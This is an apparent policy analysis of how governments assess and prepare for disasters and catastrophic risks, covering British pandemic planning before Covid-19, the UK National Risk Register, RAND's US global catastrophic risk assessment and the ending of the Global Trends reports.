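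Voters seem not to reward disaster preparation partly because it gives no money directly to individuals. Short-sightedness does not seem to explain the pattern, since voters did not reward preparation even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term. They also ignored relief that went to the whole community, such as money for clearing debris, and responded only to relief paid directly to individuals.

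After local disasters, relief spending rose with the damage in a county, but spending on preparation did not change significantly. A disaster in one field can also draw money away from another. Federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election. Healy and Malhotra attribute the drop to the shift in focus towards terrorism after 2001.

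The electoral argument better explains why governments neglect to prepare for disasters than why they neglect to assess the risk. An assessment costs very little, so a minister loses few votes by ordering one. Having one can also help the minister after a disaster, when people would otherwise ask why the danger wasn't on the list.

### Focusing events

The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers at the same time. Such an event can move a problem up the political agenda within days. His work on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents suggests that the result depends heavily on whether an organised group is ready to use the event to argue for change.

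A single event can matter so much because governments have little attention to spare. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who have time only for the next thing. Another, a senior epidemiologist, said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat emergencies as unpredictable exceptions. A focusing event briefly gets governments' attention. Astronomers had a survey to propose when a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, and American officials were already negotiating the charter of the Watch Committee when North Korea invaded the South.

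Some disasters are so rare that no focusing event ever comes. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argued in 2016 that people neglect the rarest and worst catastrophes because nobody alive has been through one and no example comes to mind. Wiener added that the prospect of blame may not deter anyone either, because a large enough catastrophe could destroy the institutions that would hold them to account. Human extinction is the most extreme case because, as Nathan and Hyams point out, people tend to judge probabilities by counting past instances, and nobody can have witnessed it.

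The frequency of large eruptions supports the first part of Wiener's argument. A magnitude 7 eruption happens about once in 625 years, so 95 percent of 30-year careers and 88 percent of 80-year lives would pass without one anywhere in the world. But nobody has lived through the impact of a one-kilometre asteroid, and NASA has looked for those since the 1990s. The pictures from Jupiter seem to have made up for the lack of experience. Rarity therefore makes neglect likely, but a vivid example from somewhere else can overcome that neglect.

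### Entries in the British register

Some new entries in the National Risk Register clearly follow events, as we would expect if governments mostly assess what has just happened. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Two years later, the government added "digital resilience failure" to the register. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) says the entry builds on lessons from that outage. The table lists this and other changes to the register.

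| Change to the register | What came before it |
|---|---|
| Severe space weather added, 2011 | No recent disaster in Britain |
| Volcanic eruptions added, 2012 | Ash cloud, 2010 |
| Disinformation added, 2020 | Attacks on telephone masts |
| Digital resilience failure added, 2026 | CrowdStrike outage, 2024 |
| Cyber attacks on data centres, water and police systems added, 2026 | More sophisticated and widespread AI, according to the Cabinet Office |
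| Disruption to Russian gas supplies removed, 2026 | Less British reliance on Russian gas |

Three of the six changes followed a particular event. The others suggest that officials can also act on a forecast or a change in the country's exposure. These six are a small selection, and a proper test would have to include every entry and the disasters that led to none. They are still enough to rule out the simplest version of the theory, that governments add a risk to the list only after something has gone wrong.

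An event can also affect how officials imagine a danger once it is on the list. The 2010 ash cloud may have put volcanic eruptions on the register, but it may also have led people to picture a similar eruption rather than one as severe as that of 1815. The register's moderate impact score for eruptions is about right for a disruption like that of 2010 but far too low for a repeat of 1815.

In the digital entry, officials seem to have avoided treating the 2024 outage as a measure of how often outages happen or how bad they can get. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a failure that could shut down communications, emergency services, transport, border control and the financial system, which goes well beyond what happened in 2024. The government also gives wide ranges for the likelihood, from 1 percent to over 25 percent, and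 for the impact, from moderate to catastrophic, though ranges this wide are not much help in setting priorities.

### When a disaster is good evidence

People can learn sensibly from disasters. The economist Lucas Davis found in 2004 that beliefs about a cluster of cancer cases fitted a model in which people used all the evidence. Gallagher (2014) suggests that people learned better from the cancer cases than from floods because the cases all came within three years, while floods are spread over decades.

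Officials can reasonably change an estimate a lot when they had little evidence to begin with. The example above assumed the equivalent of 100 years of records. If officials start with the same estimate of 1 percent but give it only as much weight as 10 years of records (a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution), thirty quiet years should lower it to 0.25 percent. One disaster in those years should instead raise it to 2.75 percent, eleven times the estimate after thirty quiet years. A single accident should therefore greatly change the assessment of a new technology with almost no history, while a single flood should change the assessment of a river with a long record very little.

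Forgetting old evidence can also be sensible if the danger is changing. Gallagher's description of the homeowners' behaviour as a failure to use information depends on the assumption that flood risks were constant from 1958 to 2007. Computer systems have changed so much over a similar period that a record of failures from the 1980s is little help in predicting the next one. Discounting old evidence would be a mistake for giant eruptions, because their frequency hardly changes.

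Some disasters also reveal a weakness that nobody had understood, even if they provide no new evidence about likelihood. The CrowdStrike outage showed how many organisations one company's error could stop at once, which was a good reason to raise the estimate of harm. The ash cloud also showed how much a fairly modest eruption could disrupt air travel, but scientists had been warning about Icelandic eruptions for years. Most of the information officials needed for an entry in 2012 was already available in 2005, so the change looks more like a late correction of an omission than a response to new information.

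Even an overreaction to a disaster can be useful if it is made to last. Gallagher suggests selling flood insurance on contracts that run for several years or renew automatically, so that people who buy it after a flood don't drop it as the memory fades. Some caution is warranted because most policies cost 30 to 40 percent more than the expected damage. After a disaster, a legislature can similarly pass a law requiring a new threat assessment every few years. Officials can then write later editions without remembering the disaster, but they need to consider threats beyond the one that prompted the law.

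## Pandemic planning before and after Covid-19

When Covid-19 reached Britain in early 2020, officials had been assessing the danger of a pandemic for fifteen years. They had renewed the national assessment every year until 2014, and again in 2016 and 2019, and had consistently ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk. The health department was responsible for the risk, the assessment followed a set method, and cabinet ministers read it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Baroness Hallett, nevertheless concluded in its first report that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic (Hallett 2024, *Module 1 report*).

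### Two scenarios with a gap between them

The assessments contained only two worst-case scenarios for infectious disease in humans, an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of a new disease other than influenza, which officials assumed would stay small.

| Assessment | Influenza: people ill | Influenza: deaths | New disease: people ill | New disease: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Half the population | 750,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
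| 2016 | 30 million | 750,000 | 2,000–10,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 32.8 million | 820,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

The chair of the Lords committee that reviewed the NSRA cited an even lower figure, of up to 100 deaths from a coronavirus.

The influenza figures are consistent with assuming that half the population falls ill and 2.5 percent of those people die. That gives 750,000 deaths if 30 million people fall ill and 820,000 if 32.8 million do. The increase in 2019 therefore seems to reflect a larger population, not new evidence about influenza.

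The health department based the other scenario on severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus that spread to many countries in 2002 and 2003. With 200 deaths among 2,000 patients, the disease would be four times as deadly to each patient as the influenza in the first scenario, but in 2019 its expected death toll was 4,100 times smaller. Nobody had written a scenario for a new disease that was less deadly than SARS but spread as widely as influenza. In 2013, an expert committee had warned the department that an outbreak of a new disease was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact more precisely. The department used the SARS figures anyway, which Hallett calls a significant error.

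Officials also made different assumptions about the government's response in the two scenarios. They left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because the effect of such measures would depend on the virus. In the 2019 scenario for a new disease, they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. The two death tolls were therefore not directly comparable.

A coronavirus pandemic was likely enough to include in the 2019 assessment. Two dangerous coronaviruses, those that cause SARS and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), had appeared in the previous seventeen years. If one in twenty such viruses goes on to cause a pandemic, the chance of one is about 0.6 percent a year and about 3 percent over five years, which would get a middling likelihood score on the current British scale. The one in twenty is only an illustration, but even one in a thousand would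 have exceeded the minimum probability that officials required at the time.

### How the influenza scenario shaped the plans

The health department's only pandemic strategy, published in 2011, assumed that Britain almost certainly could not contain a new influenza virus, either in the country where it emerged or on arrival. This assumption is more reasonable for influenza, which usually passes from one person to the next within a few days, than for SARS, which spread more slowly and which health workers had contained.

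Planners assumed the virus would spread whatever anyone did, and much of the rest of their planning followed from that. They saw the government's task as looking after the sick and managing the dead, and aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. They wanted healthy people to carry on with normal life for as long as possible, and expected to rely on voluntary advice about hygiene and staying at home when ill. They kept legal compulsion as a last resort and did not mention suppression, which means restricting contact enough to make infections fall.

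The same premise left little reason to build a system for testing millions of people. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, told the Inquiry that his agency had planned to test only for surveillance and research. For dangerous new diseases, it regarded a few hundred cases as "large scale". After the Ebola outbreak of 2013 to 2016, the health service set up a specialist programme with contact tracing and isolation, but its four new centres for airborne diseases had two beds each. According to Hallett's *Module 5 Report* (2026), the government had to build mass testing and tracing from scratch when Covid-19 arrived, at a cost of more than £25 billion.

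British officials stockpiled masks, gowns and gloves for a pandemic. According to a health department witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026), the stockpile was part of the department's influenza programme, along with "just-in-time" contracts. The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, found that the contracts for replenishing the stock failed, and that the stockpile took too little account of the range of possible pandemics and the different people who would wear the equipment. The British governments then spent about £14.9 billion on protective equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of it.

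Some of these failures would have occurred in an influenza pandemic too, so the choice of scenario did not cause them. According to a submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), 93 percent of the close-fitting respirators in the Welsh stockpile were out of date in February 2020, and some in Scotland had expired more than ten years earlier.

### The exercises of 2016

In February 2016, British officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated a MERS outbreak that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases, with about 650 possible contacts. The participants asked about South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing paper on the Korean outbreak, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department never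 assigned the actions to anyone. Officials carried out some of them at least in part, but they did not finish the Korean paper or the planning for quarantine.

Exercise Cygnus, a British pandemic exercise held in October 2016, lasted three days and involved more than 950 people. It was set in the seventh week of an imagined influenza pandemic that caused between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths, so participants could not practise stopping the virus early. The main conclusion was that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic, even one caused by influenza, which officials had spent a decade planning for.

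Ministers discussed Exercise Cygnus in February 2017 and wanted planners to describe several possible pandemics in detail and to consider "more radical measures" to control transmission. The board of officials they set up to do this work left both out of its plan. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while the government was preparing to leave the European Union without a deal. By June 2020 the government had not fully implemented 14 of the 22 lessons from the exercise.

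Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, told the Inquiry that preparing to leave the EU had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19. The preparations did add about 15,000 staff and increase stocks of critical medicines. But the board was already going to miss its deadline, and extra staff could not make up for the missing plans.

Hallett found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England had looked at the Cygnus and Alice exercises together and asked how to slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. Few people outside those two bodies had the chance to ask. Only 8 of the 42 local emergency planning groups took part in Cygnus, and the association that represents English and Welsh councils did not hear of Alice until 2022.

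### The Inquiry's findings and the replies to them

Ministers effectively abandoned the 2011 strategy when Covid-19 arrived. On 23 March 2020 they ordered people to stay at home, a measure no one had planned or rehearsed. Because no scenario included a lockdown, officials had not estimated what one would cost. The economy shrank by a quarter between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown.

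Hallett identified five flaws in the assessment of risk. Officials relied on a single pandemic scenario, and they planned for the effects of the disease instead of trying to prevent its spread. They treated emergencies one at a time, ignoring the harm the response could do. They paid too little attention to long-term risks and to people whom poverty or poor health had made vulnerable. They also did not connect the assessment to the equipment and skills a response would need. The other British governments inherited these flaws. In the Scottish assessment of 2018, for example, officials mainly replaced the British population figures with Scottish ones.

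Matt Hancock, the health secretary from 2018 to 2021, argued that assuming the virus would spread was a much bigger mistake than planning for influenza. He was probably right, although he had a motive for blaming an inherited doctrine, since he had been responsible for it for eighteen months before the pandemic. A serious plan to contain influenza would have included many of the laboratories, tracers and isolation arrangements that Covid-19 required, while a coronavirus plan that assumed nobody could stop the virus would have included very few of them. Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, "half" agreed with Hancock and added that a government also needs a plan for when containment fails.

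The Inquiry's main recommendation on risk assessment was to stop relying on single worst-case scenarios. Officials should assess a wider range of scenarios for each danger, including ways to prevent it, and consider what the country can actually do. Hallett also recommended a new strategy for emergencies that affect the whole country, which the British governments would reassess at least every three years. The 2011 strategy had gone more than eight years without an update. Officials had revised the assessment behind it several times, but this did little good because they kept the old scenario and did not revise the strategy itself.

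Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office secretariat that produced the assessments, defended the old approach, saying that nobody could plan for everything, that the system relied on adapting its capabilities quickly, and that her staff did not realistically have the capacity to develop multiple pandemic scenarios. Her first two points are reasonable, and Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, also favoured general capabilities over a detailed plan for every disease. But planners can only adapt capabilities that exist, and the scenarios determined which ones the government built. A third scenario, for a coronavirus that spread widely, would have revealed the lack of mass testing without requiring a separate plan for every virus.

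The omission looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. Experts throughout the Western world considered influenza the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett accepts that it still is. But in 2017 the World Health Organization listed SARS and MERS among the diseases most urgently in need of research, and in 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen. British officials could therefore have foreseen a coronavirus pandemic, even though they had good reasons to put influenza first.

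### South Korea and Taiwan

British officials had drawn many of the right lessons from SARS. After an exercise in June 2003 they noted the importance of contact tracing, quarantine, border checks and spare hospital capacity. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency reported that tracing and isolation had controlled SARS abroad without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment. But Britain had only one confirmed case and no deaths, and it built little in response to these lessons.

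Places that had suffered serious outbreaks did more to prepare. After MERS in 2015, South Korea added spare beds for isolation, including rooms equipped for dialysis and ventilation, and developed a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It also allowed regulators to authorise new diagnostic tests in an emergency. Taiwan, which SARS had hit hard in 2003, set up a national command centre for health emergencies the following year. In 2020 it restricted international travel early and expanded testing rapidly. It took only a few days to identify people who might have been exposed, and it required them to quarantine.

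Covid-19 killed about 51,000 people in Britain in the first six months of the outbreak, according to UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026). By the end of June 2020, South Korea had recorded fewer than 300 deaths and Taiwan had recorded seven. Britain's population is only about 1.3 times South Korea's and less than three times Taiwan's.

Taiwan and South Korea differed from other countries in more than preparation. Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's one land border is closed to ordinary travellers, so both could control arrivals more easily than most countries. But Britain is also mostly an island, so geography alone can't explain its results. Chance affected how many infected travellers arrived before anyone was looking for them. People who remembered SARS or MERS may also have been readier to wear masks and accept quarantine, regardless of how their governments had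 prepared. Experience of those outbreaks could have led to both the new laboratories and the public's caution, and simply comparing deaths can't separate their effects.

South Korea could expand testing quickly in January 2020 because it already had the laboratories, while Britain had to create most of its capacity during the emergency. How many lives the faster testing saved is much less certain, because both Asian governments used several measures at once. Hallett gives no estimate and says only that there may be lessons to learn from them. Christopher Wormald, the senior official in the British health department, thought the key difference was that South Korea could contain a much larger outbreak of a dangerous disease.

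Containment delayed the largest waves in both places until 2022, by which time most of their people had received vaccines. British planners in 2011 had thought they could not rely on local measures to achieve this kind of delay.

### A high score for preparedness

The 2019 Global Health Security Index, compiled by Johns Hopkins University and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, ranked the United States first among 195 countries, Britain second and South Korea ninth. It did not include Taiwan. The United States and Britain then had some of the higher death rates among rich countries in the first year of Covid-19.

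Raw death counts are an imperfect test of the index. Covid-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and rich countries tend to have older populations. Rich countries also test more people and keep better records, so they count deaths that poorer countries miss. These differences could hide some benefit from being prepared, but they don't explain the gap between Britain and South Korea, since both are rich and keep good records.

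The ranking relied largely on public information about what each country had in place, and Britain had many plans and advisory bodies. Hallett argues that anyone who had asked what Britain was prepared for would have been told only that it was prepared to carry out the 2011 strategy. An index can record that a country has a pandemic plan without showing that the plan assumes hundreds of thousands of people will die.

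### British planning since the Inquiry

The UK government included more general scenarios for pandemics and new diseases in the 2022 NSRA, before the Inquiry reported. It later accepted parts of the Inquiry's advice. In its July 2025 update, it promised to review the NSRA's method, including how to give alternative scenarios more prominence. It also began work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot to assess the impact of a broader range of scenarios and the country's ability to respond to them.

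Ministers declined to write a single emergency strategy for the whole United Kingdom, saying it would be unwieldy and would not suit the division of powers between its governments. They also kept the system of lead departments, although the Cabinet Office now shares the lead on emergencies that affect the whole country. They can reasonably argue that the health department knows hospitals better than the Cabinet Office does, but the health department also wrote the SARS scenario.

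From September to November 2025 the government ran Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, with thousands of participants from every part of the country. The UK government (2026) reported early findings that decision-making roles needed to be clearer, particularly for local bodies. Officials promised the full report for winter 2026. The government also plans a large national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030. These will be more frequent than the three-yearly pandemic exercises the Inquiry recommended, but they need not be about pandemics.

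The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* replaced the 2011 strategy in March 2026 and describes it as outdated. The new strategy covers five routes of transmission: through the air, through food or water, through blood or sex, by touch, and through living carriers such as mosquitoes. These routes call for different defences. Masks and distancing can slow a respiratory virus, while a mosquito-borne disease might require insect control.

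Officials drafted the plan for respiratory pandemics first and tested it during Exercise Pegasus. The health department was due to start adapting it to the other four routes of transmission in 2026. Ministers have set aside about £1 billion for health protection in the current spending period, and funding after that will depend on future budgets. The strategy also includes testing that laboratories could expand to the whole population, a capacity that was missing in 2020.

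The new Biothreats Radar combines government data with public reports of outbreaks and serves 14 departments and agencies, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). Officials tested it in the Pegasus exercise and then used it during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026.

The scenarios have improved too, though less than the strategy. UKHSA's health security assessment, published in June 2026, covers 22 risks and has separate entries for influenza and coronavirus pandemics. In the influenza scenario, 33.5 million people fall ill over two years, and 4 percent of them, about 1.3 million, need hospital care. A quarter of those patients need the highest level of critical care. The economic cost is £1.9 trillion.

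The coronavirus scenario is milder, with 10 million confirmed infections and 100,000 deaths in the first year. Its virus is about as severe and as easily spread as the one that causes Covid-19. Developers produce a vaccine and begin to distribute it after about three months, compared with most of a year in the real pandemic. Three months is an optimistic assumption for a worst case, though it may be a sensible goal, and planners who rely on it could underestimate how long hospitals and schools would have to cope without a vaccine.

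UKHSA has also linked some of its small scenarios to larger ones. Its bird flu scenario has 2,000 human cases and 500 deaths before the authorities regain control, much like the old scenario for a new disease, but this time the agency refers readers to the influenza pandemic scenario in case the outbreak keeps growing. The entries for Ebola and Nipah virus, which spread by contact, have no larger scenario to link to, because the agency wrote pandemic scenarios only for respiratory diseases. It acknowledges that this may skew the results towards those diseases.

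The agency left out Disease X because it did not think its method suited an entirely hypothetical threat. It expects an unknown disease to resemble one of its existing scenarios, but says nobody can guarantee this. Officials before 2020 made a similar assumption when they let influenza represent every pandemic. The assumption is safer with several scenarios than with one, but it is weakest for routes that have no pandemic scenario. UKHSA says future editions may add some, and in a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026), the agency commits to begin developing worst-case scenarios for every route.

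## Why some assessments are repeated and others lapse

UKHSA can add the missing pandemic scenarios only if it is still producing its assessment in a few years, which isn't guaranteed. US law requires an assessment of global catastrophes every ten years, but there is no visible office to write the next one. The US also published a long-range forecast every four years from 1997, until a new director of national intelligence abolished the team that produced it.

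### What keeps an assessment going

If a law sets a date for an assessment, everyone can see when officials miss it. Permanent staff know where the data are, and their jobs depend on producing the next edition. A budget line means nobody has to find the money again each time. An assessment is also more likely to be repeated if someone asks for it, such as a committee that holds a hearing on it. A minister is less likely to drop an assessment if people would notice and complain.

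The Annual Threat Assessment has most of these advantages. The 2026 edition was late, but Gabbard still had to deliver it and answer questions from two committees.

Organisational theory helps to explain why staff and repetition matter. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison argued that much of what looks like a government's choice results from large organisations following standard procedures. Soviet crews in Cuba, for example, laid out their missile sites in the same pattern they used at home, which helped American analysts recognise them. On this view, what an organisation did this year is the best predictor of what it will do next year.

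*Organizational Learning* (1988), a research review by Barbara Levitt and James March, covers how such procedures develop. Organisations turn lessons from the past into routines, which can outlast the people who devised them. But rarely used routines are harder to recall.

The theory predicts that a yearly assessment will continue almost automatically, while one done every ten years will easily lapse. If 15 percent of an office's staff leave each year, 85 percent of the people who wrote the last edition are still there after one year, but only about 20 percent (0.85^10) are still there after ten.

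It also predicts that repeated assessments will keep their old mistakes. Levitt and March described a "competency trap", in which an organisation sticks with an inferior procedure because it has become good at it. British officials' repeated use of the SARS figures for any new disease looks like an example. Levitt and March also warned that people learn the wrong lessons when they misjudge how actions and results are connected. After thirty years without a catastrophe, for instance, one official may conclude that the assessment is working and another that it is unnecessary.

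### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The U.S. Code makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) jointly responsible for assessing global catastrophic risk. They must work with senior officials from across the government, including the national security adviser and the head of NASA. The first report was due by 23 December 2023, with another due every ten years. The reports go to two Senate committees and two House committees.

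Congress requires each report to give expert estimates of the total risk of global catastrophe and extinction over the next 30 years. Each report must also estimate the likelihood and harm of the most worrying dangers separately, where "reasonably feasible and credible". It must list all potential threats, even very unlikely ones, and forecast whether the risk will change significantly over ten years.

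The act also requires DHS to add the strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs as an annex to each of the government's interagency emergency plans. Planners must assume that the armed forces are fighting or otherwise unable to help much. FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year after DHS adds the annex, and DHS must report to Congress within a year of the exercise.

The act sets no deadline for the annex. If DHS never writes it, the deadlines for the exercise and the report never take effect. The act also gives the secretary no new authority, except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

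Four senators had introduced a stronger bill in June 2022. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) would have created an interagency committee within 90 days and required the strategy within a year. It also called for a report, with a budget proposal, on whether the government could keep working through a catastrophe. The committee would have included a representative of the Director of National Intelligence, whom the final law does not name. The original bill required only one assessment, and Congress added the ten-year cycle. But Congress also dropped the committee, the budget proposal and the deadline for the strategy, all of which would have helped keep the work going between reports.

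### RAND's assessment of six dangers

DHS and FEMA gave the first assessment to a research centre that RAND runs for the department. RAND announced it in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, on 31 October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) states that its results do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy. The law required DHS to assess the risks, but this disclaimer meant the department did not have to defend the report's judgements as its own.

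The researchers searched databases for unclassified studies of six dangers. For each one, they asked how it could cause harm, how bad the harm could be, what governments could do about it and how good the evidence was. They did not make probabilities their main result, and they doubted that a structured survey of experts would give reliable figures for dangers that are very new or poorly understood.

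| Danger | Likelihood | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Constant or lower |
| Asteroid or comet | 30 m wide: once in about 100 years; 300 m: 100,000 years; 3 km: 10 million years | Constant or lower |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Rising |
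| Severe pandemic | No overall figure | Rising |
| AI | No figure | Apparently rising, by an uncertain amount |

The researchers attributed the changes in risk to four main factors: the pace and kind of technological change, the state of international cooperation, failures of human development that make societies less stable, and interactions between the dangers. They were more confident in some parts of the evidence than in others, and had little confidence in anyone's understanding of how a catastrophe might lead to the collapse of civilisation.

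RAND's summary table makes the danger from large volcanic eruptions look rarer because it covers only supervolcanoes, which produce about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. Magnitude 7 eruptions are about ten times smaller but happen 24 times as often. Over 30 years, the chance of a supervolcanic eruption is about 0.2 percent, and the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption is about 4.7 percent. RAND chose the narrower category because Congress had used the word "supervolcanoes".

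Willis and colleagues did not list an estimate of the total 30-year risk among the tasks they had undertaken, although the act requires one. Such a total might mean little, because it would depend mostly on which estimate for nuclear war the researchers chose, even before they added pandemics and AI. If the chance of a nuclear war is 80 percent over a century and the annual risk is constant, the chance over 30 years is 1 − 0.2^0.3, or about 38 percent. With the lowest estimate, it is close to zero.

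RAND's other argument against relying on probabilities is weaker. Willis and colleagues said that the six dangers arise from such different processes that comparing them by probability would hide more than it revealed. They instead plotted the quality of the evidence against the geographic extent of the harm. This plot can help officials choose between research and immediate planning, but it doesn't show which danger is worse. Congress has to divide money among different dangers, and a rough comparison with wide ranges would be more useful than none.

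The chapter on AI is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 the researchers found little empirical evidence about the likelihood or severity of an AI catastrophe, and little rigorous modelling. They thought AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous, destabilise governments and infrastructure, or leave humans without power over their own affairs. In their table of possible measures, they marked response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because the form of the disaster was too uncertain. The next report isn't due until December 2033, which is far too long to wait for a new assessment of AI.

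### What followed the first report

There is little public evidence of what happened next. No published annex, after-action report, exercise, budget line or permanent office for the work has turned up. DHS may have done some of it privately. FEMA, for example, does not publish the results of its largest exercises.

The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026) lists those exercises and doesn't mention any under the act. The 2024 exercise simulated a hurricane in Hawaii. The current one, which began in April 2026 and will run into 2027, simulates terrorists helping to carry out cyber attacks on infrastructure. It could test some of what the act's strategy would need, but its scenario falls far short of a global catastrophe. Senior national security officials often guide the choice of scenario, so FEMA can't simply decide to hold a different kind of exercise.

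The exercises show how a legal deadline can keep a program going. Since 2006 the law has required FEMA to test the country's readiness at least every two years. The series has continued under presidents of both parties and through several changes of name. FEMA cancelled most of the 2020 exercise because it was busy with Covid-19, but held the next one in 2022.

FEMA has probably become less able to keep up less frequent work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that workforce cuts had "led to a loss of leadership and institutional knowledge", according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Government watchdog dings FEMA for staff reductions and lack of planning*. New staff can learn the biennial exercise from colleagues who ran the last one, but they have very few chances to learn an assessment done every ten years that way.

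Congress may also run short of members who ask about the act. Rob Portman, the senator who introduced the bill, left office less than two weeks after it became law. Gary Peters, a co-sponsor, leaves in January 2027. Their successors could take up the subject, but nothing in the law gives them a reason to before 2033.

### Two assessments that were not sustained

DHS produced the Strategic National Risk Assessment in 2011 to compare the main dangers to the United States and support a presidential directive on preparedness. Officials had a working draft of an update by 2015. A year later, DHS asked RAND to design and carry out a new assessment of natural and man-made dangers, published as RAND (2018). There is no sign of a later edition in the original series.

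The replacement shows that DHS was still interested in comparing risks. But when officials start again with a new method, later readers can't easily tell whether a danger has changed or only the way it is measured. In its National Preparedness Report, FEMA (2024) referred readers to the ATA for international threats, and to a homeland security review and a separate DHS threat assessment for domestic ones.

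The planning framework lasted longer than the assessment. OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* describes the National Preparedness Goal, which DHS published in 2015, as a central part of American risk management. A government can therefore keep using a plan after it stops updating the assessment that informed it.

Global Trends had a much longer history. The National Intelligence Council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* introduces the seventh edition and describes the reports as looking about two decades ahead. The reports had permanent staff, and the council timed them for the start of each presidential term, when new officials would be writing their security strategy.

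In August 2025 Gabbard announced that she was eliminating the staff, known as the Strategic Futures Group. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* says the group pushed a partisan agenda, and that the draft of the 2025 report broke professional standards and "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". Outsiders can't judge whether the draft broke professional standards without seeing it. Conflict with the president's priorities is a poor reason to reject a forecast, because a president may need to hear about dangers that don't fit current policy.

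Former officials told The New York Times that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the reports had ever served a political agenda. He had a stake in the argument too, since the team had prepared much of its recent work while he was in office.

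The decision was part of a wider shift away from long-range work. Gabbard also told the agencies' research arm to concentrate on near-term problems. She moved the biosecurity centre's main functions into other offices, on the grounds that acting on global health was outside ODNI's core mission. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that the reorganisation would leave ODNI with about 1,300 staff, down from nearly 2,000 in February. Straight Arrow News reported that the other changes overshadowed the closure of the futures group, so stopping its work did little political damage.

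Restarting Global Trends would be difficult. Analysts spend months under one administration preparing each edition so that it is ready for the next administration. Unless a team is working on a new edition by 2028, the president who takes office in January 2029 will have no report.

Seven months after closing the group, Gabbard presented the ATA. She controlled both the ATA and Global Trends, which makes them useful to compare. The clearest difference is that a statute requires the ATA, while Global Trends seems to have been produced only by custom. But the ATA was also more acceptable to the administration, since Gabbard could organize it around the president's priorities.

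The end of Global Trends shows a limit to the theory of routines. From Allison's argument we would have expected an eighth edition, yet one director was able to stop the series after 28 years. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee had also ended once a defence secretary wanted to abolish it. Routines keep an assessment from being forgotten, but a powerful opponent can still end it. A law gives better protection from opponents, but the 2022 act suggests that a law without staff or money can produce little more than one report. The search for asteroids has done better with a legal target, a permanent office and regular reports to Congress.

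### The objection that nobody reads the reports

Critics of mandatory reports say officials end up writing them to satisfy the law and nobody uses them. FEMA's National Risk Index, which ranks American counties and neighbourhoods by their risk from 18 natural hazards, gives this objection some support. FEMA uses the index to meet the requirements of another law passed in 2022.

GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026) found that FEMA had not considered what users would need to apply the index to their decisions. Some state emergency managers told the auditors that it added minimal value to their planning and that they weren't sure how to use it in that work. Others do use it, including Maryland's emergency department, which identified places with a high risk of coastal flooding and few transport links. The auditors spoke to too few people to show which experience is more typical.

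The index also shows that a legal duty doesn't always lead to repetition. FEMA updated it in December 2025, but five months later officials said they had no plans to update it again, although they acknowledged that the law required them to review it. GAO recommended that FEMA test how much the results depend on its choices of data and method whenever it makes a significant change. DHS refused, saying this was unnecessary because no updates were planned.

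Britain's pandemic assessments before Covid-19 are stronger evidence that repetition alone achieves little, although in that case ministers did read them.

Duplication is also a fair complaint. ODNI argued that the National Intelligence Council already monitored several of the dangers ODNI's specialised centres covered. Merging offices that do the same work could save money without leaving a gap. But this argument doesn't apply to Global Trends, because the ATA mainly covers the next year and can't replace a twenty-year forecast.

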